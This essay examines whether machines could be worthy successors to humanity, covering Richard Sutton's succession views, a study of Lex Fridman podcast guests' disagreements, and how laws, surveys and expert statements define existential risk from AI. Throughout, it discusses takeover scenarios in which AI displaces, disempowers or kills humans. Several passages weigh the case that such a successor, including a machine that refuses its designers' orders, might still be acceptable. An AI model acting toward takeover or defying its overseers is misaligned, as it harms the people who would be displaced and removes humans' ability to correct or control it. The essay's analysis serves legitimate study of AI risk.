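In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, the computer scientist Richard Sutton suggests that we view AI as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". In the published interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel introduces him as a founding father of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards.

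Richard Sutton expected that super-intelligent agents would take several decades to create and thought the result would be an "unalloyed good" for the world, according to *Experience beats knowledge*, a report in the National University of Singapore's NUS News. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, a news report from the year he won the Turing Award, he believes that part of humanity's role in the universe is to create intelligent machines, which will design new things in turn. He had earlier put the chance of something like artificial general intelligence at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040.

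Even if the arrival of such machines is inevitable, that doesn't make it good. The sun will inevitably make the Earth uninhabitable, but that is no reason to take pride in it. Inevitability might still be a reason to stop resisting and use our efforts elsewhere. But Sutton's claim is that somebody will inevitably build very intelligent machines, which leaves open what those machines will want and whether they will feel anything. These questions matter more as it becomes more certain that some kind of successor will arrive.

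Much the same applies to our role in the universe. Parents have a role in producing children, who usually outlive them, and most are glad of it. But this depends on how the children turn out, and parents don't normally expect their children to get rid of them.

Sutton also makes a moral argument that doesn't depend on any prediction about the universe. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as mere slaves. He warned against keeping them in an inferior position and suggested that they might eventually assert their place as our "successors". He also thought people would inevitably use technology to augment their abilities, and that we should already be considering how much freedom these "enhanced" beings should have. His successors may therefore include people who have changed themselves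 as well as machines, and nothing in these reports suggests that he wants anyone to die.

The argument about slavery depends on the systems having interests of their own. A machine that feels nothing and wants nothing in any sense that matters can't be a slave. If it does have interests, the argument is strong, but it supports freedom or equality rather than succession. Abolishing slavery didn't require the former owners to die out. We also sometimes restrain beings who matter as much as we do. Doctors may quarantine a patient who has done nothing wrong while they don't yet know whether the disease is dangerous. A similar quarantine for AI could be justified for a while, although people who profit from the machines' work would be tempted to extend it forever.

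Sutton connects his moral argument with a political one. In *The future of AI* he compares the politics of AI to that of people, and says that in both we should avoid centralized control based on fear and seek decentralized cooperation. This conflicts with the view of Bostrom, who thought that a singleton might be the only way to stop competition from causing a whimper. Sutton could reply that cooperation is itself an advantage, so the machines that work well together will flourish. That is plausible, but beings can cooperate very well on projects that none of them enjoys.

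In *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, Faggella interviews Sutton for a podcast series about the "worthy successor". The podcast's stated purpose includes asking technologists and policy leaders how we should "define and create" one. Asking this presupposes that humans may eventually give way to something else, and that some successors wouldn't deserve to replace us. This is close to Bostrom's position, since both accept the outcome only if the successor meets some standard.

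Bostrom's definition suggests judging a successor by what it does with the future, regardless of how it comes to power, so the violent and peaceful versions receive the same verdict. Most people would want to add that a worthy successor must treat the people it replaces decently. The machines that kill everyone in one night would then be unworthy by definition, even if they lived splendidly for billions of years. But "unworthy" would no longer mean that the future had been wasted, so we would need separate words for a successor that does wrong and one that achieves nothing.

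Another argument for succession rests on the impartial premise that the value of a life doesn't depend on species, rather than on destiny or the rights of machines. If machines can live longer and happier lives than we can, using less energy, and if we should bring about as much value as possible, then we should want the machines to have the resources. Greaves gives humans special importance among animals partly because of their high capacity for well-being. That reason seems to support succession too, since machines might have an even higher capacity.

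Many people would reject the premise that we should bring about as much value as possible. Others might accept it for machines and frogs but hesitate to apply it between humans, since we don't think a cheerful person's life is worth more than a gloomy person's. Even if we accept every premise, the argument gives us a reason to create happy machines but hardly any reason to remove humans. Humans need very little of the universe, so machines could have nearly all of it while we stayed where we are.

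A totalist might answer that the Sun is worth taking too, because its energy could support more machines than people. On that view, the peaceful replacement would be better than permanent coexistence, but only by about one hundred-billionth of the galaxy's value. Acting on so small a gain would be reckless when the judgment that machines are conscious at all could easily be wrong.

### What podcast guests disagree about

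In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) tried to find where optimists and pessimists about AI diverge. They studied long interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose guests have included many AI researchers and executives. The paper came out in December 2025, and a September 2026 revision covers nearly every episode from April 2018 to March 2026.

Two AI models separately summarized what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then broke the summaries into conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated premises. A third model compared their work and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions from 364 guest appearances. For existential risk, the models paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one from a different person. They judged that 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs disagreed, and looked for the disagreements from which the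 others followed.

About 40% of these root disagreements were about causes, such as whether designers can keep control of a complex system, and 26% were about forecasts. Only 11% were about what is good or bad, compared with the roughly 17% that Truong and colleagues would have expected from how common such premises were. This suggests that most of these speakers want similar things but disagree about what will happen.

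The optimists and pessimists who discussed succession seem to have expected similar futures but felt differently about them. Four speakers on the optimistic side argued that AI could carry Earth's life onward. They reasoned that biological humans are fragile, whereas machines can hibernate and repair themselves, so machines could take life and the human legacy to other planets even if biological humans died. Two speakers on the pessimistic side started from almost the same premises and concluded gloomily that biological intelligence is a brief phase and the long-term future belongs to machines.

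Six speakers on the pessimistic side expected AI to become a successor species, with humans marginal or obsolete. Two others worried that AI or some other technology might wipe out all consciousness, and with it everything valuable. Someone with this second worry could still welcome conscious machines, but the objection to humans becoming obsolete would apply to any successor.

Four speakers out of hundreds of appearances are too few to show how common the hopeful view is, even among podcast guests, and most guests were probably never asked about it. The finding that values matter little also depends on the method. In an earlier version of the analysis, which covered fewer episodes and used somewhat different categories, moral disagreements made up only about 1% of the roots. If two people both assume that humans should survive, the analysis won't count that shared value as a disagreement,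 although it may be the most important premise either of them has.

### Whether a worthy successor would come by default

Someone could accept that conscious, happy machines would be worthy successors and still expect the machines we actually build to be nothing like that. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that training reveals little about what a powerful AI will come to want, which is a reason for such pessimism. If developers can't choose an AI's final goals, they can't choose to give it a good life or concern for the lives of others. Most goals a machine might have by accident don't involve friendship, beauty or anybody's happiness.

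The speakers in the podcast study also disagreed about this. Twelve argued that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would displace or kill us, since most possible goals leave no place for humans. Four argued that genuine intelligence involves weighing many goals at once, and that a system clever enough to destroy the world would also be clever enough to reason about ethics. The second argument resembles Müller and Cannon's and is open to the same reply, that a machine might understand ethics without caring about it.

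A machine that lacks the goals we intended could still be a worthy successor. It might refuse its designers' orders and go on to live a rich life with others of its kind, while a machine that obeyed perfectly might feel nothing. A disobedient machine would be more likely to be worthy if advanced intelligence usually brought consciousness, or if machines that learned from human writing picked up some of our concerns, but nobody knows whether either is true.

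Bostrom's 2002 paper uses his simulation argument as some indirect evidence about what posthuman beings would be like. If many advanced civilizations ran large numbers of detailed simulations of their ancestors, almost all minds like ours would be simulated. People who believe they aren't living in a simulation should therefore think either that we are almost certain never to reach the posthuman stage or that almost no posthuman civilization contains individuals who run many such simulations. Since wealthy, free beings with humanlike motives might well want to run them, Bostrom concludes that a posthuman world is less likely than we might have thought to contain many such beings.

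The evidence is weak, because it depends on guesses about what such beings would do with their computers. It also isn't clearly evidence of a bad outcome. Simulating human history in detail would mean recreating its wars and plagues, possibly with real suffering, and a worthy successor might refuse to do that because it was kinder than we are.

Bostrom also warns that we may overestimate the probability of scenarios that make good stories. He asks when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly went extinct without another civilization taking its place. This is a reason for caution about stories of replacement, whether hopeful or frightening, because machines that inherit the universe make a much better plot than machines that kill everyone by accident and then break down.

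If good successors are possible but unlikely to arrive by default, the case for waiting is strong. Suppose a successor built today would have a 10% chance of being worthy, and a century of research would raise this to 60%, with a 5% chance that some other disaster would destroy everything first. If a worthy successor is worth 100 and any other outcome is worth 0, building now has an expected value of 10, while waiting has an expected value of 0.95 × 60, or 57. Building now would be better only if the chance of disaster during that century exceeded about 83%.

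The figures are invented, and two of the assumptions behind them could be wrong. Research might not improve the odds much, particularly if nobody finds a way to tell whether a machine is conscious. It may also be impossible for any one person or country to wait if others are determined to go ahead. Waiting still has an advantage, because humanity could hand over the future later but probably couldn't take it back from something more powerful than itself.

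### Loyalty to human beings

All these arguments about good and bad successors rely on the premise that the future's value doesn't depend on who lives in it. Many people don't accept that. They might agree that the machines would be happier than us and still want humans to continue, just as they would save their own child from a fire before a stranger's more talented child.

Greaves says that human extinction would plausibly be a massive catastrophe both from a partial point of view, with special concern for humans, and from an impartial one. If machines with good lives replaced us, the impartial reason to call our extinction a catastrophe might disappear, but the partial one would remain. Her claim that replacement need not be a catastrophe is only about the impartial point of view, so someone who is partial to humans can accept it and still mourn humanity.

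The usual objection to this partiality is that it resembles racism. People have used group loyalty to defend terrible things, and it doesn't excuse treating outsiders as worthless. The comparison has some force against someone who would torture a conscious machine for a trivial human benefit, but much less against someone who just wants there to be humans in a thousand years. Parents can love their own children most and still recognize that other people's children matter just as much, and a small nation can try to keep its language alive without wronging its neighbors.

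This kind of partiality is a limited guide. The machines could be partial to machines for equally good reasons, so it can't show from a neutral position whether humans or machines should have the stars. It is also unclear what partiality implies when humans freely choose to stop having children. We could urge them to reconsider, but it would be strange to force them to have children out of loyalty to humanity.

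Another argument against replacement is that we value some things as the particular things they are. Most of us would refuse to exchange an old friend for a wittier and more generous one, even if we accepted the comparison. Humanity might be valuable to us in the same way. But every generation already replaces the one before it. In a hundred and fifty years humanity will consist of entirely different people, and hardly anyone thinks it will have been exchanged for something else. So what we want to preserve must be some kind of connection between the generations, and we then have to ask whether machines could have it too.

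Bostrom (2013) quotes Robert Adams's idea of loyalty to a project shared across generations. For people who feel this loyalty, how machines replace humanity matters a great deal. The machines might be continuing the same project if they had grown up among us, learned our songs from people who loved them, and were still arguing with our philosophers when the last human died. They would have a much weaker claim to be our heirs if they had killed us and found the songs in our archives. Someone who felt no such loyalty could object that a long history doesn't make a project good, since feuds also pass from parents to children.

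## Laws, surveys and reports that speak of human extinction

In 2022 the United States Congress defined existential risk only in terms of human extinction. It was probably not taking a position on machine successors, since officials had to apply the definition and they can understand human extinction without a theory of what makes a future valuable. Researchers who survey AI experts, and experts who warn the public about AI, have also tended to refer to the human species. Their wordings, like Bostrom's, cover the most familiar disaster, in which machines kill everyone and achieve nothing, but they often differ from his on other outcomes.

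### The American statute

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of the greatest dangers to humanity and to report to Congress every ten years. Pielke notes in *Global Existential Risks* that the law had support from both parties and that the department has since published its first assessment.

*Title 6—Domestic Security* of the U.S. Code defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". A July 2022 amendment on the House Rules Committee website (2022) has the shorter phrase "the risk of human extinction". The final wording in the Code may be slightly broader, since it could cover worldwide infertility, which would lead to extinction but leave billions of people alive for decades.

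Neither version mentions lost potential, so a permanent world dictatorship isn't an existential risk under the Act unless it would kill everyone. Neither requires the extinction to be premature, a condition Greaves added because humanity will die out someday anyway. Read literally, the definition therefore covers every possible future. It may also cover descendants who flourish after evolving into another species, if "human" means *Homo sapiens*. Congress is unlikely to have intended either result.

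The Act has a separate term, global catastrophic risk, for events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Both a permanent dictatorship and a pandemic from which the world recovered in twenty years might qualify. Bostrom would put them in different categories because only the dictatorship is permanent.

### The question AI researchers answered

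The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The surveys' best-known question asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this wording and reports that the 1,321 answers in 2023 had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The paper also adapted the question for the audience of a later survey at Harvard.

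The newest results are from December 2024, although AI Impacts published them only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. It had invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, and about a tenth replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled from.

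The second half of the question covers futures in which people survive, so it is much broader than the definition in the Act. But respondents have to decide for themselves what "disempowerment" means. Suppose machines govern the world forever, and do it so well that people live longer and more freely than they do now. Two researchers who both expect this future could still give different answers, because one might count it as a permanent loss of human control while the other might not think it "similarly severe" to everyone dying.

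*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the same question. The researchers call the result "existential risk", though the question is not about lost potential or what might succeed us. The models' agreement with the human median is weak evidence about the future, since they were trained on human writing and may be repeating estimates from it.

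### Warnings about extinction and loss of control

In 2023 a group of AI experts signed a one-sentence statement, which International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reprints. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares this risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement doesn't specify whose extinction. Nearly everyone takes it to mean ours, but a reader of Bostrom's paper could take it to mean the end of all Earth-originating intelligent life, which would not have happened if happy machines outlived us.

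One signatory, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Its references include works on human extinction, such as RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, and on loss of power, such as Dung's *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment through AI*. The two subjects differ because people who have lost all their power may still be alive.

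Journalists sometimes treat loss of control and extinction as the same. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano may well think that loss of control would lead to extinction, but he doesn't say so in the quoted words. Nate Soares is explicit in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, where he says he means "the last human drawing the last breath".

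### Why some researchers keep humanity as the subject

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh considers Bostrom's wording but decides against it, defining existential risks as potential outcomes that would bring the "extinction of humanity or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive". She calls her choice of "humanity" pragmatic because most scholars and members of the public who discuss existential risk from AI are concerned with humans and their civilization. The term also matches the stated missions of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which say they are developing AI "for the benefit of humanity". She adds that the choice doesn't make other sentient beings less important morally.

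These are good reasons to use a word that readers will recognize, but they don't support the view that only humans matter, and she doesn't claim they do. She also says, not quite accurately, that Bostrom's definition covers all sentient beings. It refers to intelligent life, so it leaves out mice and could include a machine that feels nothing.

Her definition refers to humanity but covers more than extinction, and her argument depends on that broader scope. She thinks smaller harms from AI, such as disinformation and surveillance, could weaken institutions over many years until a modest shock caused an irreversible collapse, which most people might survive. If she had counted only extinction, she would have had to show how a failing democracy leads to everyone's death.

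In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a research agenda for AI developers, Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020) chose extinction as a narrower target because of its "relative concreteness, and agreeability". Computer scientists can have a more focused discussion if they agree on the outcome they want to avoid, and nearly all of them want the human species to survive.

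Critch and Krueger call an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humans have and no group of humans could then stop or reverse the change. They call a prepotent system "misaligned" if it would create conditions that the human species can't survive, though they acknowledge that other researchers might choose a different threshold. By their definitions, a system that kept a few thousand people in a comfortable reserve and used the rest of the planet for itself would be prepotent but not misaligned.

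Critch and Krueger also note two complications that bear on successors. First, people might let themselves die out even though they could have prevented it at every stage, so the paper advises careful readers to read "human extinction" as "involuntary human extinction". Second, if computer emulations of human minds carried on after the last biological human died, it would be unclear whether humanity was extinct. Critch and Krueger leave this open because they suspect the answer makes little difference to most current safety research.

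Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki separate what the other wordings combine. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three ways in which AI could end or ruin the human future:

- In human extinction, no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- In irreversible civilizational collapse, people may survive but permanently lose the capacity to maintain or rebuild a viable civilization.
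- In permanent human disempowerment, people lose all meaningful influence over where civilization is going, with no realistic way to get it back, even if they are healthy and rich.

Sienicki and Sienicki concede that a species could disappear without its future being lost, since descendants or other successors might continue its civilization. They class extinction as existential on the assumption that it would also destroy humanity's prospects. They say that anyone who drops this assumption has to define continuity and revise the classification. Defining continuity is a large task, because it requires deciding which machines would count as continuing our civilization.

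### Four outcomes under each wording

The table applies the wordings to four futures. In the first, free and comfortable people never advance beyond roughly today's technology. In the second, machines kill everyone and do nothing worthwhile afterwards. In the third, a selfish upload rules over living humans forever and wastes nearly all of the future. In the fourth, humans are gone and worthy machines flourish. Because several of the wordings are about AI, AI is assumed to be the cause of all four.

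| Wording | Stagnation | Flawed machines, humans dead | Selfish upload, humans alive | Worthy successor, humans gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's 2002 definition | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| U.S. Code | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2023 statement | No | Yes | No | Yes, if it means human extinction |
| AI Impacts question | No, if people keep their power | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Kasirzadeh | Depends on what "thrive" means | Yes | Yes, if people can no longer thrive | Yes, unless "humanity" includes the machines |
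| Critch and Krueger | No | Yes | No | Only if the extinction was involuntary |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | No, if people keep their capacity and influence | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the machines count as continuing our civilization |

Every wording leads to the same verdict on the flawed machines. Most public arguments about AI concern that case, which may be why people can use these definitions interchangeably for years without noticing a problem. In the other three columns, the verdict under American law is the opposite of Bostrom's.

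The human-centered wordings also differ in whether they cover the upload. A law or statement only about extinction doesn't, while the survey question and the Sienickis' third category probably do. "Human-centered" therefore describes two positions, one about whether people are alive and one about whether they still have any say.

### The case for speaking of humans

People who disagree about everything else could agree on whether humans were extinct, except in odd cases such as emulations. They could also agree on much of what would cause extinction. Critch and Krueger point out that people need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, and temperatures and air pressures within narrow limits, whereas machines already work under the ocean and on Mars. An engineer can check whether a plan would keep the air breathable, but there is no comparable list of physical conditions for a worthwhile future.

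Extinction also has a track record, of a sort. Critch and Krueger note that nature hasn't wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. If it has happened s times in n trials, the estimated chance that it happens in the next one is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no extinctions in 100 centuries, this gives a probability of 1/102, or about 1%, for a natural extinction in the next century. They call the calculation naive, and it doesn't cover dangers that didn't exist before, such as AI. But nobody could make even this estimate for lost potential. Humanity may already have permanently lost its best futures without anyone noticing, so we can't count the centuries in which that happened.

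A definite claim is also easier to attack, which helps anyone trying to find out whether it is true. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects in the Scripps News article that predictions of extinction must be falsifiable to count as scientific. In the same article, Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, argues that a design for a lethal virus is a long way from a working one, because many steps have to go right in the right order. Objections like his are possible because Soares predicts the death of literally everyone. If he had predicted only that humanity would lose its potential, it would be harder to know what evidence to ask for.

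People with different values can also agree that extinction would be terrible. Critch and Krueger avoid saying what would benefit humanity, because people's preferences conflict, change and are often unclear. A transhumanist and a religious conservative could both work on Critch and Krueger's agenda without discussing whether anyone should become posthuman.

This relies on only one value judgment, which nearly everybody shares. Including disempowerment in a definition brings back the disputed judgments. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that people would have to decide which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Someone who already lives under a dictator may think that most of humanity has very little influence to lose.

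If almost any machine that killed us would go on to waste the future, then human extinction is also a good practical proxy for what Bostrom cares about, at least for AI. Suppose that one in twenty such machines would be a worthy successor. Preventing human extinction would then prevent a wasted future 95% of the time, and in the other 5% it would still prevent the deaths of eight billion people.

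### What the human-centered wording misses

The proxy works less well for futures that people survive. A policy can make extinction less likely but a permanent dictatorship more likely, as with the strict world government in the discussion of maxipok. Officials who looked only at existential risk as the Act defines it would record an improvement. They could count the dictatorship under global catastrophic risk, but that category also includes disasters from which people recover, and the definitions don't distinguish those from a dictatorship that is nearly as final as extinction.

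The wording can also lead a machine's designers to choose the wrong target. A machine trained only to prevent human extinction could confine a small, healthy population and still pass every test of whether humans were alive.

Definitions that refer only to human extinction do not distinguish between possible successors to humanity. Suppose a disease has made everyone permanently infertile, and the last generation has time to build one kind of machine to send to the stars. They could build conscious machines that love music and one another, or unconscious ones that only build more factories. By Bostrom's definition, this choice could determine whether an existential catastrophe occurs, but if the definition refers only to human extinction, the catastrophe is certain either way.

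Few people face that decision, so a law can reasonably ignore it. The omission matters more to developers who influence what future machines will want. Even if they do everything they can to keep humans alive, they have a reason to prefer machines that would do something worthwhile if that effort failed, and a definition based only on human survival can't account for it. A safety team could aim to build such machines while still trying to keep humans alive.

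### Why estimates under different wordings don't compare

One person can honestly give several probabilities, depending on the definition. Suppose a forecaster has these beliefs about what AI will bring by 2100.

| Future | Probability |
|---|---|
| Everyone dies and machines waste the future | 6% |
| Everyone dies and worthy machines flourish | 1% |
| People live permanently under a machine that wastes the future | 5% |
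| People live permanently under a machine that uses the future well | 4% |
| People stay in control but can never advance | 2% |
| None of these | 82% |

With the same beliefs throughout, the forecaster puts the probability of human extinction at 7%. Her probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment is 12% if only the wasteful ruler counts, and 16% if the good one does too. Her probability of an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense is 13%.

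Nobody could calculate the 13% from the 7% alone. With a 7% chance of extinction, the chance of an existential catastrophe could be zero if every successor were worthy and every surviving society used its future well. It could be between 93% and 100% if every surviving society were bound to waste its future.

A consistent person can't think extinction more likely than "extinction or disempowerment" over the same period, because the second includes the first. So the newest AI Impacts median implies that at least half of the respondents, if they were consistent, thought the chance of extinction alone was 10% or less. It doesn't imply that the median for extinction was 10%.

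Different time limits make estimates as hard to compare as different endpoints do. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The newspaper's summary of the article changes this to "this decade", which leaves only about four years. His figure is similar to the survey median, but the survey question has no deadline and includes disempowerment. If the risk stayed at 10% in every decade, the chance of extinction within a century would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Hubinger's estimate doesn't imply this, since the risk might be concentrated in the next few years.

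Other estimates of 10% cover catastrophes that can fall far short of extinction. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk from AI and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant over a million deaths (about one person in 8,000), over $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The same article reports that an earlier forecasting tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%.

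Differences in wording don't explain every disagreement. The tournament's 3% and Hubinger's 10% are both estimates of the chance of human extinction, and his covers a much shorter period, so he is more worried than the typical forecaster there. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts that chance at about half, according to a Czech news report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The report gives no deadline for his estimate, but deadlines alone would hardly explain so large a gap.

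Small changes to a question can matter too. Before the Harvard event, the audience's average answer was 50.5%, about three times the mean in the 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists several possible reasons for the difference: the audience had chosen to attend, more than two years had passed, people picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and the organizers had added the word "unimpeded" in parentheses. The two averages don't show how much each contributed.

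AI Impacts has found an even stranger framing effect in questions about timing. Portfolio reports that researchers in the 2024 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Occupations are presumably made up of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain by what the researchers expected to happen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main limitations of expert surveys. Questions about "human extinction" and "loss of humanity's potential" could also get very different answers, since these two descriptions of automation did.

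Estimates for separate endpoints are also hard to combine. Suppose someone gives each of the Sienickis' three outcomes a 10% chance. Multiplying the chances of avoiding them gives 0.9³, or about 73%, which suggests a 27% chance that at least one will happen. But if humans go extinct, they also lose their civilization and their influence. If the other two outcomes can happen only through extinction, the chance of at least one is 10%. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against this multiplication because the outcomes aren't independent, and against directly combining estimates that have different deadlines or assume different starting events.

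A survey could avoid much of this by asking separate questions with the same deadline. It could ask for the chance that no humans will be alive in 2100, and the chance that humans will be alive but permanently without influence. For each case, it could then ask how likely whatever controls the future is to realize a large part of the future's potential value. Respondents would disagree most about this last question, partly because they value different things, but readers could at least see which questions they disagreed on.
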